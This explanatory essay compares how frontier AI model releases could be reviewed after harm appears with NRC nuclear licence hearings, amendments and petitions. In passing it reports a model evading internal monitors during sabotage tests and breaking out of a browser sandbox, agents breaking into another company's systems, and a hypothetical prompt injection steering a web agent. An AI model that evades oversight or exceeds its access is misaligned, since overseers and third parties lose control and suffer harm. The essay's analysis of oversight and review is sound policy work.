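# Reviewing decisions to release frontier AI models after harm has appeared

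## What a release decision is and how it can be reviewed afterwards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The company that trains it, its developer, decides when to release it, meaning when to make it available outside the company. No US federal law requires a public hearing first. Tests before release reveal some of the harm a model can do. Other harm appears only once many people use the model for purposes the developer never tested, or once the developer connects it to new tools. Someone who suffers that harm may then want an agency or a court to examine the release again. Any procedure for doing so is a form of post-release review. How much review is possible depends on who decided to release the model and under what law.

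### How a model reaches the public

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published an account of most of the steps that led to the release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after several days of internal tests it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Critical is a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety policy, which ties measured capabilities to the safeguards the company must have in place. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying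 computer. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, making it the company's first model to reach that level.

The policy allows OpenAI to release such a model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened them. Its evidence included jailbreak tests, in which testers try to talk a model out of its restrictions. Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, reports that Astra sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks when testers instructed it to. OpenAI weighed this against results in which Astra respected restrictions better than Sol had, and released the model. OpenAI had written the standard, run or arranged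 the tests, and judged whether the results were good enough. A licensing agency might have reached the same conclusion, but somebody outside the company could have appealed it.

By then OpenAI had been using Astra internally for some time. A developer's internal use of a model, whether in research, testing or operations, comes before release and carries its own risks. Before OpenAI let its staff at large use Astra models as coding agents, it required the models to pass tests of alignment (roughly, whether a model keeps to what its developer intends) and go through a period of restricted use.

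OpenAI widened outside access in steps. A small group of testers received the advanced cybersecurity functions first, and a programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, was to follow. Other customers got a version that refuses more. OpenAI expected the launch safeguards to interfere with legitimate work more than it wanted in the long run, and planned to keep adjusting them. What a customer can do with the model in December may therefore differ from what OpenAI evaluated in August.

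The system card's change log shows how quickly a release can change after launch. Six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of the alignment tests, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. On 22 September it corrected Astra's results on a health benchmark, which a misconfiguration had distorted, and added two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On 29 September it added "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. If a dot did serious damage in November, the injured person could blame the release of the model on 3 September, the launch of the product on 29 September, or some later, unannounced change to a safeguard. If the time limit for a challenge runs from the date of the decision, the deadline depends on which of these counts as the decision.

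Astra is a hosted model, which means it runs on computers that OpenAI or a partner controls, so the company can alter it or cut off access. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the model's parameters, the numbers produced by training, and anyone can download them. The stages before publication can be much the same as for a hosted model, but nobody can recall the copies afterwards, and an order against the developer would leave most of them running.

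### Whose decision it is in the United States

A company can lawfully release a frontier model without a licence, meaning official permission, whereas it needs one to operate a nuclear reactor. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is the main federal text on the subject and leaves this unchanged. President Donald Trump signed it on 2 June 2026.

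In section 3 of the order, Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to some of them. The director of the National Security Agency uses the classified process to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The public release may come later, and the order does not provide for public comment at either stage.

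Two clauses of the order matter most for anyone who wants to challenge a release. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because it leaves officials whatever powers they hold under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against two models from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government or "any other person". A hospital hit by a cyberattack could not sue on the ground that officials skipped the 30-day examination, or that the developer never offered the model for it.

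The agencies finished the framework in early August and kept it private. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports, citing people briefed on it, that it applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. It places no restrictions on open models once they are released. It also has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that their models cause before release, according to the sources in Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). All of this rests on unnamed sources, because the text was still unpublished when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) assessed the framework on 13 October. If the sources are right, the examination is aimed at national security and would have little to do with a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous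 medical advice.

Observers disagree about whether the arrangement is voluntary in practice, and their dispute affects what a court could review. In late June the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to a memo quoted in a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT. On 8 July Axios reported a "green light" for the broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this amounts to government approval and that the action against Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer. The Center is an advocacy group and a critic of the administration, but the Foundation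 for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already called the scheme involuntary preapproval in June.

A White House official told Quartz (2026) that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies." Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic, which weakens the case that OpenAI was responding to a threat. The government clearly influenced the timing of GPT-5.6, but the public evidence does not show that it could lawfully have stopped the launch, or that it claimed to be deciding anything.

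### Why there is usually nothing for a court to review

In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body's decision was lawful. The judges ask whether the body had the power to make the decision, followed the required procedure and gave adequate reasons. They do not decide what the best choice would have been. If the decision was unlawful, they can set it aside or send it back to the body to reconsider. OpenAI is a private company, so its decision to release Astra was not open to judicial review.

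Someone harmed by GPT-5.6 might instead challenge the government's part in its release, arguing that the July go-ahead was a "license" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs most challenges to federal agencies. The Act defines a license to include an agency's approval or other form of permission. But unless another statute provides for review, the Act allows it only for final agency action, and in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) the Supreme Court held that such an action must complete the agency's decision-making and have legal consequences. The law did not require OpenAI to get permission, so it is hard to name a legal consequence of receiving it. Documents showing that officials had threatened a binding order would help the challenger. So far there is no published decision for a judge to review, and the White House denies that it approves releases at all.

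Without a public decision, there is also no occasion for a hearing, where people can present evidence and argument to whoever decides. A prior hearing is one held before the decision takes effect. Outsiders did examine Astra before its launch, but OpenAI selected them. This kind of scrutiny is growing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will study its internal models and safeguards, some of them before release. Six large companies have also agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These arrangements may well catch dangers that a public hearing would miss, since the evaluators can see training data and source code. But they don't give people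 whom the model may affect any right to be present, object or appeal.

A petition is a formal request to an agency or a court to hear a case or take action. Where the law grants a right to petition, the recipient normally has to give some kind of answer, whereas an ordinary complaint may go unanswered. Standing is the legal interest a person needs to sue. Federal courts require a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant's conduct caused and that a ruling could relieve. Hugging Face, the AI company whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, could point to such an injury, but a citizen who merely thinks Astra is too dangerous to sell could not.

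A deadline is the last day a person can bring the challenge. Many federal statutes allow 60 days from an agency's decision. If a 60-day limit had applied to Astra's release, it would have expired on 2 November 2026, regardless of what anyone discovered afterwards.

### Four routes that remain

The simplest option is to file a complaint asking an agency to act. For example, an agency that polices deceptive business practices can investigate a developer's claims about safety without any special AI statute. The complainant needs no lawyer and usually no standing, but the agency controls everything that follows, including whether to open an investigation. Since no agency licensed the model, the complaint cannot ask the agency to reconsider a permission and has to allege a breach of some other law.

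The government can also act on its own initiative and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The export controls of June 2026 had that effect on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which the public had been able to use until then. An order can take effect within hours on a hosted model. But the power is blunt, and the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that developers can lose a flagship product with little warning, under criteria the public has never seen. Injured users cannot make the government use the power. Members of Congress have introduced bills on such orders, and the Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict a model to come with disclosure and access to the courts.

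Judicial review becomes possible once an agency has acted on a complaint or issued an order, because there is then a public decision to review. This helps developers more than the people a model has harmed. A developer under an order has an obvious injury and a specific act to challenge. A complainant whom the agency has turned away must challenge a refusal, and American courts usually let agencies choose whom to pursue. Even if the complainant wins, the court will often only tell the agency to reconsider, and the model stays on the market in the meantime.

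A civil suit against the developer requires no public decision. The claimant argues that the company broke a legal duty, and the court can award money or order the company to change its conduct. At least eight states are already suing OpenAI over harm that they attribute to its released chatbot, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California's suit, filed on 16 November 2026, is less directly about release. It concerns how OpenAI develops and tests its models, and one of the two models in the July incident was never released, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. California has asked the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. OpenAI answers that every major laboratory has identified the same problem. If California won, the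 judgment might change how OpenAI prepares its next release without affecting any model already on sale.

A lawsuit can thus compensate an injured person without undoing the release, and that person need not be involved in an order that does undo it. Two questions remain about each of these procedures. Can anyone use it to reopen the release itself, so that an agency or a court restricts or withdraws the model? And does it work for harm that appears late, after the deadline has passed and the developer has changed the model several times?

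## Nuclear licence changes that take effect before a hearing

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and supervises civilian reactors in the United States, must approve any change to the terms of a reactor's licence. People who live near the plant can contest the change. But for more than 40 years, the NRC has been able to let a plant run on the new terms before hearing objections, if it finds that the change raises no significant safety question. Anyone contesting the release of an AI model would also be arguing about something already in use but, unlike the reactor's neighbours, would have no public decision to challenge.

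### Two kinds of hearing

Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 provides for two kinds of hearing, one mandatory and one contested. The NRC must hold a mandatory hearing on every application to build a power reactor, after 30 days' notice, even if nobody objects. Congress added this requirement in 1957. At the time, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and members of Congress thought its licensing lacked transparency, according to the NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026). Congress separated the two jobs in 1974 but kept the mandatory hearing, which applies to permission to build and not to later changes at an operating plant.

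The NRC holds a contested hearing only if someone requests one. It must grant a hearing to any person "whose interest may be affected" by a proceeding to grant, suspend, revoke or amend a licence. That person must show such an interest, usually by living near the plant, and raise at least one contention, a specific objection to the application supported by facts or expert opinion. An objection that the company's earthquake calculation leaves out the new storage racks might qualify, but a general claim that nuclear power is dangerous would not. Judges from the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, an NRC body with legal and technical members, then hear the evidence and can approve the application, attach conditions or refuse it.

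Many changes to a nuclear plant need no licence amendment, so nobody can demand a hearing on them. Under section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations (10 CFR 50.59), an owner may alter equipment or procedures without an amendment if the change does not alter the plant's technical specifications and stays within eight limits. For example, the change must cause no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident. The owner judges whether a change qualifies, and NRC inspectors can check the records later.

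### The gas at Three Mile Island

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and radioactive krypton-85 gas collected in the reactor building. The gas hindered the clean-up, so in June 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved a plan to vent it into the atmosphere. Steven Sholly and other residents wanted a hearing first. The NRC refused because it had found that the change involved "no significant hazards consideration". At the time the statute used this phrase only to let the NRC skip the 30 days' notice of an amendment, but the NRC thought it could skip the prior hearing as well.

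The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed in *Sholly v. NRC* (1980). It held that the finding excused the NRC from giving notice, but not from holding a hearing before the amendment took effect if an affected person asked for one. The court also treated the venting order as a licence amendment because the order let the owner do something the existing licence did not allow. The residents won in November, but the owner had finished venting the gas in July.

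The ruling meant that one request from a neighbour could hold up any amendment, even a trivial one, for as long as the hearing lasted. In January 1983 Congress added section 189a(2), which lets the NRC put an amendment to an operating licence into effect at once, even while a hearing request is pending, if it finds that the amendment involves no significant hazards consideration. The next month, the Supreme Court vacated the *Sholly* judgment and sent the case back for reconsideration. The NRC still cites its power under section 189a(2) at the start of its regular public notices, such as the *Biweekly Notice; Applications and Amendments to Facility Operating Licenses and Combined Licenses* (2026).

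The 1983 amendment kept the right to a hearing and changed only its timing. Its drafters recognized that if a change had irreversible consequences, a hearing held afterwards would in practice come too late for the public's views to count, so in their conference report they told the NRC to be especially sensitive to such changes. The NRC included a similar caution in 10 CFR 50.92(b), giving a significant increase in radioactive emissions as an example. Venting krypton would seem to be such a case.

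### From the application to the later hearing

The owner starts the procedure by sending the NRC its application together with an analysis of three criteria in 10 CFR 50.92(c). The NRC may find no significant hazards consideration only if operating the plant with the change would not:

- involve a significant increase in the probability or consequences of an accident previously evaluated;
- create the possibility of a new or different kind of accident from any previously evaluated; or
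- involve a significant reduction in a margin of safety.

A change that fails any one of these criteria has to wait for a hearing if an affected person requests one. The accidents "previously evaluated" are mainly those in the plant's safety analysis report, such as the loss of cooling water through a broken pipe. The owner had to submit this report to get its licence and must keep it up to date. The criteria determine only whether a hearing comes before or after the change takes effect. NRC staff must separately decide whether each amendment is safe enough to approve. When the NRC first issued the criteria in 1983, it gave examples of changes that would probably qualify for immediate effect, such as correcting an error or adding a restriction, and of changes that probably would not, such as significantly relaxing the basis for a safety limit.

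The NRC then publishes the application and its proposed finding in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The statute requires these notices at least every 30 days, and in April 2026 the NRC moved from publishing them every 28 days to about every two weeks (NRC, 2026). The public normally has 30 days to comment on the proposed finding and 60 days to request a hearing on the amendment. For a notice of 30 December 2025 covering six plants, comments were due by 29 January and hearing requests by 2 March, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Eyes Safe Changes at Six Nuclear Power Plants*. The NRC also consults the state where the plant is located, but the state cannot veto or postpone the finding.

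Once the comment period ends, the NRC can make its finding final and issue the amendment. In the December example, a plant could have been operating under its amended licence in early February, about a month before the deadline for requesting a hearing. Neither critical comments nor a pending hearing request prevents this.

Two exceptions shorten the procedure further. In exigent circumstances, when there is no time for 30 days of comment, the NRC can allow two weeks, or notify people around the plant through local media and give them a reasonable time to respond. In an emergency, it can act without advance notice and invite comments and hearing requests afterwards. An emergency here means that a delay would shut the plant down, force it to cut its output, or stop it from restarting or returning to full power, whether or not people nearby are in danger. The owner must explain why it could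 not avoid the situation, and the NRC will refuse to skip the comment period if the owner caused the emergency by applying late.

Both exceptions still require a finding of no significant hazards consideration. If the change involves significant hazards, the NRC must offer a prior hearing even in an emergency, unless the public is in imminent danger and the NRC has to issue an order.

| Type of change | Public comment on the finding | Contested hearing, on request |
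|---|---|---|
| No significant hazards, ordinary timing | 30 days, before the change | May follow the change |
| No significant hazards, exigent | About two weeks or less, before the change | May follow the change |
| No significant hazards, emergency | After the change | After the change |
| Significant hazards | No such finding to comment on | Before the change |

In a hearing held after the change, the licensing board still examines the admitted contentions and can impose conditions or reject the amendment. The owner has to prove its case, and the staff's earlier finding does not bind the board. But by then the owner may have installed the new equipment and operated it for months. A person who missed the 60-day deadline can file a late hearing request, or petition the NRC under 10 CFR 2.206 to take action against the plant, but both routes have obstacles.

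10 CFR 50.58(b)(6) bars any petition or hearing request challenging the NRC staff's finding that let an amendment take effect before a hearing, although the Commission may review the finding on its own initiative. A neighbour can therefore argue before the board that the amendment is unsafe, but not that the hearing should have come first. The bar has a practical justification, since a dispute over the timing could take as long as the hearing itself. But it leaves the staff to decide whether the hearing comes first unless the five commissioners or a court step in, and a court challenge usually has to begin within 60 days of the NRC's decision.

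### The finding that failed in court

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned one of the NRC's findings of no significant hazards consideration in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (1986). Pacific Gas and Electric wanted to store more spent fuel at Diablo Canyon, its coastal California plant, which is near an offshore earthquake fault. Denser racks would raise the capacity of each of the plant's two storage pools from 270 fuel assemblies to 1,324. The NRC made the finding and issued the licence amendments in May 1986, before holding the hearing that local groups had requested.

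The groups pointed out that the new racks would stand free in the pool and, in an earthquake, could slide into one another or into the walls. In September the court ruled that the NRC had broken its own rules, because such a collision was a possible accident of a new or different kind. NRC staff could approve the racks only if satisfied that they would withstand an earthquake, but that did not justify the finding, because the criterion is only whether a new kind of accident is possible. How well the racks would survive such an accident was a matter for the hearing.

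Pacific Gas and Electric had to wait for the hearing, which the licensing board held in 1987 before approving the denser fuel racks. The groups' victory in court gave them a chance to test the company's evidence but did not change the result. Their case was stronger than most because they could name a physical event that earlier studies had not covered, and because a Senate committee working on the 1983 amendment had written that it did not expect such racks to qualify for immediate effect.

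### Faster hearings in 2026

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its hearing procedures three times in 2026. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress had told it to work faster. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, required deadlines for licensing decisions and a simpler hearing process.

Two of the changes concern only the mandatory hearing on construction. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), a rule adopted in April and effective 15 May, removed the requirement that the presiding officer make environmental findings. This requirement followed *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), in which a court held that the agency could not exclude environmental issues from its hearings. The NRC now reads that judgment as requiring only equal treatment of environmental and safety issues, so that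 a hearing need not produce environmental findings if it need not produce safety findings. It also reads section 189a as not prescribing any findings or any particular way of holding the hearing.

The NRC used this freedom in its June policy statement. Previously, the mandatory hearing was held near the end of the licensing process to check whether NRC staff had reviewed the application properly. The public could read the documents but not take part. Now a staff facilitator runs a public meeting about 30 days after the NRC accepts an application for review. Each person may speak for up to five minutes at a time, within a comment period of up to three hours, and can send written comments for another two weeks. The policy also applies to applications already under review, according to the NRC (2026).

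The NRC argues that people can now contribute before the staff have finished their work. The watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert objects, in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026* (2026), that the new hearing produces no findings and no binding outcome. The objection is sound because, although speakers may well influence the staff, nobody has to rule on what they say, and nobody independent of the staff has to check the completed review. Congress did not need to amend section 189a for this to happen. A law that gave people a right to "a hearing" on an AI model, without specifying what the hearing must decide, would leave an agency similar discretion.

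The third change matters more for licence amendments. In March the NRC proposed new procedures for contested hearings in *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026). National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC published the final rule on 3 November and that it applies to proceedings noticed from 3 December. Under the rule, judges start taking evidence as soon as practicable after admitting a contention, whereas before they generally waited for NRC staff to complete their review. NRC staff estimated in March that cutting out the intermediate phase would save a year or more, according to ANS's *NRC shares details on proposed rules to streamline hearing timelines* (2026).

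The NRC now assigns cases to one of three tracks. Most licence amendments go on the "focused" track, which the NRC expects to take roughly 11 to 13.5 months. The simplest cases, including certain increases in a reactor's power, go on an "expedited" track of less than six months. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) gives the limits as 18, 12 and 6 months, but National Law Review describes 18 and 12 months as the usual schedules for the underlying applications.

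Faster hearings could narrow the gap that Congress opened in 1983 between when a licence change takes effect and when judges rule on it. The NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, said the contested hearing would finish no later than the staff's technical review, The Vanguard USA reports. If he is right, judges may often rule on a disputed amendment before the staff are ready to issue it, but nobody has used these procedures yet. The NRC can also still use its 1983 power to act before the judges rule.

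The rule leaves the test for who may request a hearing unchanged, but petitioners must now identify the legal requirement behind each contention and specify whether the application gets something wrong or leaves it out. The NRC dropped plans to limit representation by non-lawyers and to make opponents argue the merits before the judges had admitted a contention. The March proposal would have allowed 30 days from the notice to request a hearing in most cases, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuke Drama Shortcut*. Neither National Law Review nor the NRC announcement carried in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) mentions whether the final rule kept that limit. For notices from 3 December onwards, an opponent is therefore safer going by the date printed in the notice than counting on 60 days.

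### The three criteria applied to a model update

Suppose a developer did need a federal licence for a hosted model, and an agency used the NRC's criteria to decide which updates could take effect before a hearing. The model reads web pages and summarises them. An update would let it log in to websites as the user, fill in forms and make payments. The developer's approved safety analysis covers one relevant accident, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page and the model follows them and gives the user a false summary.

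The criterion about known accidents carries over fairly well. Suppose the model handles a million tasks a day, one in a hundred involves a page with hidden instructions, and the model obeys them 0.2% of the time. That makes 20 incidents a day, both before and after the update. The probability of an incident stays the same, but the consequences get worse, because a stranger who could previously only make 20 people read a false summary can now act inside their accounts, perhaps including their bank accounts. The agency would have good reason to call this a significant increase in consequences and require a prior hearing.

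The answer is less clear if the developer adds a confirmation step that stops 19 of the 20 unauthorised payments a day, because the remaining one might be better or worse than 20 false summaries. Nuclear engineers can compare many accidents by the radiation dose people would receive, but the agency would have no common unit for comparing an unauthorised payment with a false summary. It could judge each kind of harm separately, but it would have to decide in advance how large an increase would be significant.

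The criterion about new kinds of accident seems easy to apply at first. A model that can fill in forms might book every free appointment at a clinic or cancel an order for the wrong customer. It could harm people who never used it, even without any hidden instructions. None of this was possible when the model only wrote summaries. Under the reasoning of the Diablo Canyon judgment, the possibility of such errors is enough to require a prior hearing, even if the developer shows that they would be rare or mild.

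This result depends on how the developer described the old accidents. If its analysis had listed "the model causes harm after misunderstanding a task", the clinic's lost appointments would arguably not be a new kind of accident. A developer that listed a few vague headings might therefore face no prior hearings, while a short, precise list would lead to many. A reactor owner has much less freedom in describing accidents, because NRC guidance sets out which ones it should analyse and NRC staff review the analysis before granting the licence. US law provides no such list for AI models. Developers choose which dangers to test for and how broadly to define them, so the agency would first have to establish a common baseline of analysed accidents.

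The criterion about safety margins is the hardest to apply to AI models, because a margin is the distance between a result and a limit, and AI tests have no agreed limit. For a reactor, 10 CFR 50.46 limits the calculated temperature of the metal around the fuel to 2,200°F during a loss-of-coolant accident. If an amendment raised the calculated peak from 1,900°F to 2,100°F, the margin would fall from 300 degrees to 100, and experts could argue about whether the reduction was significant. An AI test also produces a number, such as Astra's refusal rate in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. If the update cut a refusal rate from 97% to 95%, the agency could tell that the safeguard had weakened but not how much margin remained.

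Frequent updates would also cause difficulties. OpenAI's September additions to Astra's system card came a week apart. With 30 days for comment on each, the public would still have been commenting on the first when the second arrived. An agency would probably need its own version of 10 CFR 50.59, so that developers could make minor changes without prior approval. Because a developer could avoid hearings by classing every update as minor, the agency would also have to check those classifications closely.

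If the update took effect before the hearing and the hearing then went against it, the developer of a hosted model could switch off payments and logins within hours, although it could not undo every transaction the model had already made. If the same update were made to an open-weight model, the developer could not retrieve it after publication, just as the krypton released at Three Mile Island could not be retrieved. The NRC's caution about irreversible changes would then be a strong reason to hold the hearing before publication.

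## Asking the nuclear regulator to act on a plant already running

Suppose a neighbour discovers a danger at a reactor five years after the NRC issued its licence. The deadline for a hearing on the licence has passed, but the neighbour can still petition the NRC to act against the plant. If the NRC is considering a change to the licence at the time, the neighbour may be able to raise the new information in a hearing on that change, even after the usual deadline for objections. The NRC can also impose stricter terms on its own initiative, but a neighbour who thinks those terms are too weak will probably not get a hearing on them.

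### A petition without a deadline

Under 10 CFR 2.206, any person may ask the NRC to modify, suspend or revoke a licence, or to take any other proper action. *Requests for action under this subpart*, the text of the rule on the government's eCFR website, requires the petition to specify the action and the facts behind it. The rule sets no time limit. Petitioners need neither a lawyer nor standing, so someone in Oregon can petition about a reactor in Florida.

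Petitioners can also ask for much less than closure. The NRC's *Receipt of Request for Action Under 10 CFR 2.206* (2006) concerns a petition about releases of radioactively contaminated water. The petitioners asked the NRC to demand information from plant owners so that it could check their compliance with its rules and assess the threat to public health.

The NRC's executive director for operations passes each petition to the director of the office responsible for its subject. A petition manager contacts the petitioner, and NRC managers and staff form a petition review board. If the petitioner asks for immediate action, the board considers that request first. It then recommends whether to accept the petition for full review, reject it or combine it with another. The petitioner can address the board but cannot question NRC staff under oath or obtain documents from the plant's owner.

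A petition fails at this stage if it makes general claims without supporting facts, or if it raises an issue that NRC staff have already reviewed without adding significant new information. A petition complaining that all reactors are dangerous would fail, but one with a maintenance record showing a cracked pipe that NRC staff had never examined should pass. The screening therefore suits people whose grounds arose after the licence was issued, the same people the hearing deadline excludes.

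If the board accepts the petition, the office director sends a proposed decision to the petitioner and the owner for comment, then issues a final one. The director must, "within a reasonable time", either start a proceeding against the plant or explain the refusal in writing. The guidance in force in 2017 allowed 120 days from the acknowledgement letter for the proposed decision, and another 45 days after the comment period for the final one, so an answer could take more than five months and still be on time. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017) sampled four petitions and found proposed decisions that were 23 and 56 days late.

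The NRC's commissioners then have 25 days, which they can extend, to review a refusal for abuse of discretion if they choose to. The petitioner cannot ask them for a review.

### How often petitions succeed

Petitioners rarely get the order they want. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that the agency received 38 petitions in fiscal years 2013 to 2016 and issued no orders in response.

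An older count overstates how often petitioners succeeded. In May 2012 an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board asked NRC staff to list every time since January 1975 that they had granted a petitioner the substantive relief sought. According to the board's *Memorandum and Order*, the staff listed 142 decisions, but these included partial grants and even some denials, and the board told the staff to amend the list. Even if all 142 had been successes, that would be fewer than four a year.

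The NRC does penalise people who break its rules. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports 71 escalated enforcement actions against companies and individuals in 2025, and 73 in 2024. This category is broader than orders, so the figures are not directly comparable with the audit's. But the NRC tells prospective petitioners that most enforcement starts with its own staff.

Some of the 38 petitions may have lacked evidence, and an owner may fix a problem while a petition is pending, making an order unnecessary. The lack of orders therefore does not prove that the NRC ignored good petitions. The NRC could have checked whether it had by assessing the procedure periodically, as it promised in 2003, but the auditors found no evidence of any formal assessment. They concluded that staff followed the guidance, although some staff called the screening criteria subjective. One criterion let staff reject a petition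 if another "proceeding" was under way, but did not clearly define the word. The NRC rewrote the guidance in 2019.

The best-known petition to have helped bring about major action concerned the Millstone plant in Connecticut. George Galatis, an engineer at the plant's owner, filed it with the activist group We the People in August 1995. He alleged that operators routinely moved Unit 1's entire core into the spent-fuel pool during refuelling, contrary to the unit's licence. The NRC confirmed the central allegation and looked for similar problems at the site's other two reactors. By spring 1996 all three were out of service, and Unit 1 never restarted. In 1997 the NRC fined the owner $2.1 million for violations across the site.

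Galatis had advantages that few petitioners share. He had inside knowledge of the plant, he could point to a breach of its licence, and *Time* magazine put his story on its cover. A petitioner who argues that a plant is unsafe even though it complies with its licence has a harder task.

### Indian Point after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the environmental group Riverkeeper tried to make that argument in a petition about Indian Point, a nuclear plant on the Hudson about 35 miles north of midtown Manhattan. One of the hijacked aircraft had flown down the river close to the plant. The NRC and its predecessor had licensed the plant's two operating reactors in the 1970s, so the time for a hearing on those licences had passed decades earlier.

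On 8 November 2001 Riverkeeper asked the NRC to shut the reactors temporarily while it reviewed their security. Riverkeeper also asked for a no-fly zone with the means to defend it, new evacuation plans that accounted for a terrorist attack, and the transfer of spent fuel from water pools to dry casks. It wanted the plant closed permanently if the NRC could not ensure its security.

On 25 February 2002 the NRC ordered all operating nuclear plants, not only Indian Point, to strengthen their security. In the final decision, issued on 18 November 2002, a year and ten days after the petition, the director refused the shutdown but counted the February orders and other measures as meeting some of Riverkeeper's concerns. The commissioners let the decision stand. It is hard to tell whether the petition influenced the security orders, because the NRC had its own reasons to issue them after the attacks.

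Riverkeeper sued, and in *Riverkeeper v. Collins* (2004) the federal appeals court in New York dismissed the case without deciding whether the Indian Point plant was safe. The plant's reactors closed in 2020 and 2021 under an agreement the owner reached with Riverkeeper and New York State in January 2017.

### Why courts leave refusals alone

The New York court was applying *Heckler v. Chaney*, which the Supreme Court decided on 20 March 1985. On the same day, the Supreme Court decided in *Florida Power and Light v. Lorion* which court should hear a challenge to a refusal under section 2.206.

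Joette Lorion wrote to the NRC asking it to suspend the licence of a reactor at Turkey Point in Florida. The NRC treated her letter as a petition and refused. The appeals court in Washington held that she had to start in a district court, because the NRC had not held a hearing. The Supreme Court disagreed and sent such cases straight to the courts of appeals. Judges there can work from the NRC's own record, and if that record is inadequate, they can send the matter back to the NRC for more explanation. Starting in a district court would only have added another round of review. But the justices did not decide whether courts could review such a refusal at all.

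Most of the answer came from *Chaney*, a case about lethal injection. Prisoners on death row had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop states from executing people with drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The FDA refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. Before it acts, an agency has to consider whether someone has broken a rule, whether it would win, and whether the case deserves its limited staff and money. The Court thought agencies could weigh these things better than judges. It added that an agency generally does not coerce anyone when it declines to act, so people have less need of a court's protection.

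A challenger can overcome the presumption if the statute gives the agency guidelines for using its enforcement powers, because a court can then check whether the agency followed them. The justices also left open whether courts could review a refusal when the agency wrongly believes that it has no power to act, or when it follows a general policy so extreme that it amounts to abandoning its legal duties.

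Petitioners have tried to use these openings against the NRC. The NRC had indicated in earlier decisions that it would start a proceeding if a petition raised a substantial health or safety issue, and petitioners argued that this gave judges a standard to apply. The appeals courts in Boston and Washington rejected such challenges in *Massachusetts Public Interest Research Group v. NRC* (1988) and *Safe Energy Coalition of Michigan v. NRC* (1989) because they thought the phrase left too much to the NRC's judgment. Riverkeeper argued in 2004 that the NRC had abandoned its duty to protect the public. This was hard to sustain because the NRC had just ordered every plant to improve its security, though not through the measures Riverkeeper wanted.

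Petitioners therefore know from *Lorion* which court to go to, but that court will usually dismiss the case under *Chaney*. The NRC has to give reasons for a refusal, but judges will rarely examine whether they are sound.

### Adding a late objection to a hearing

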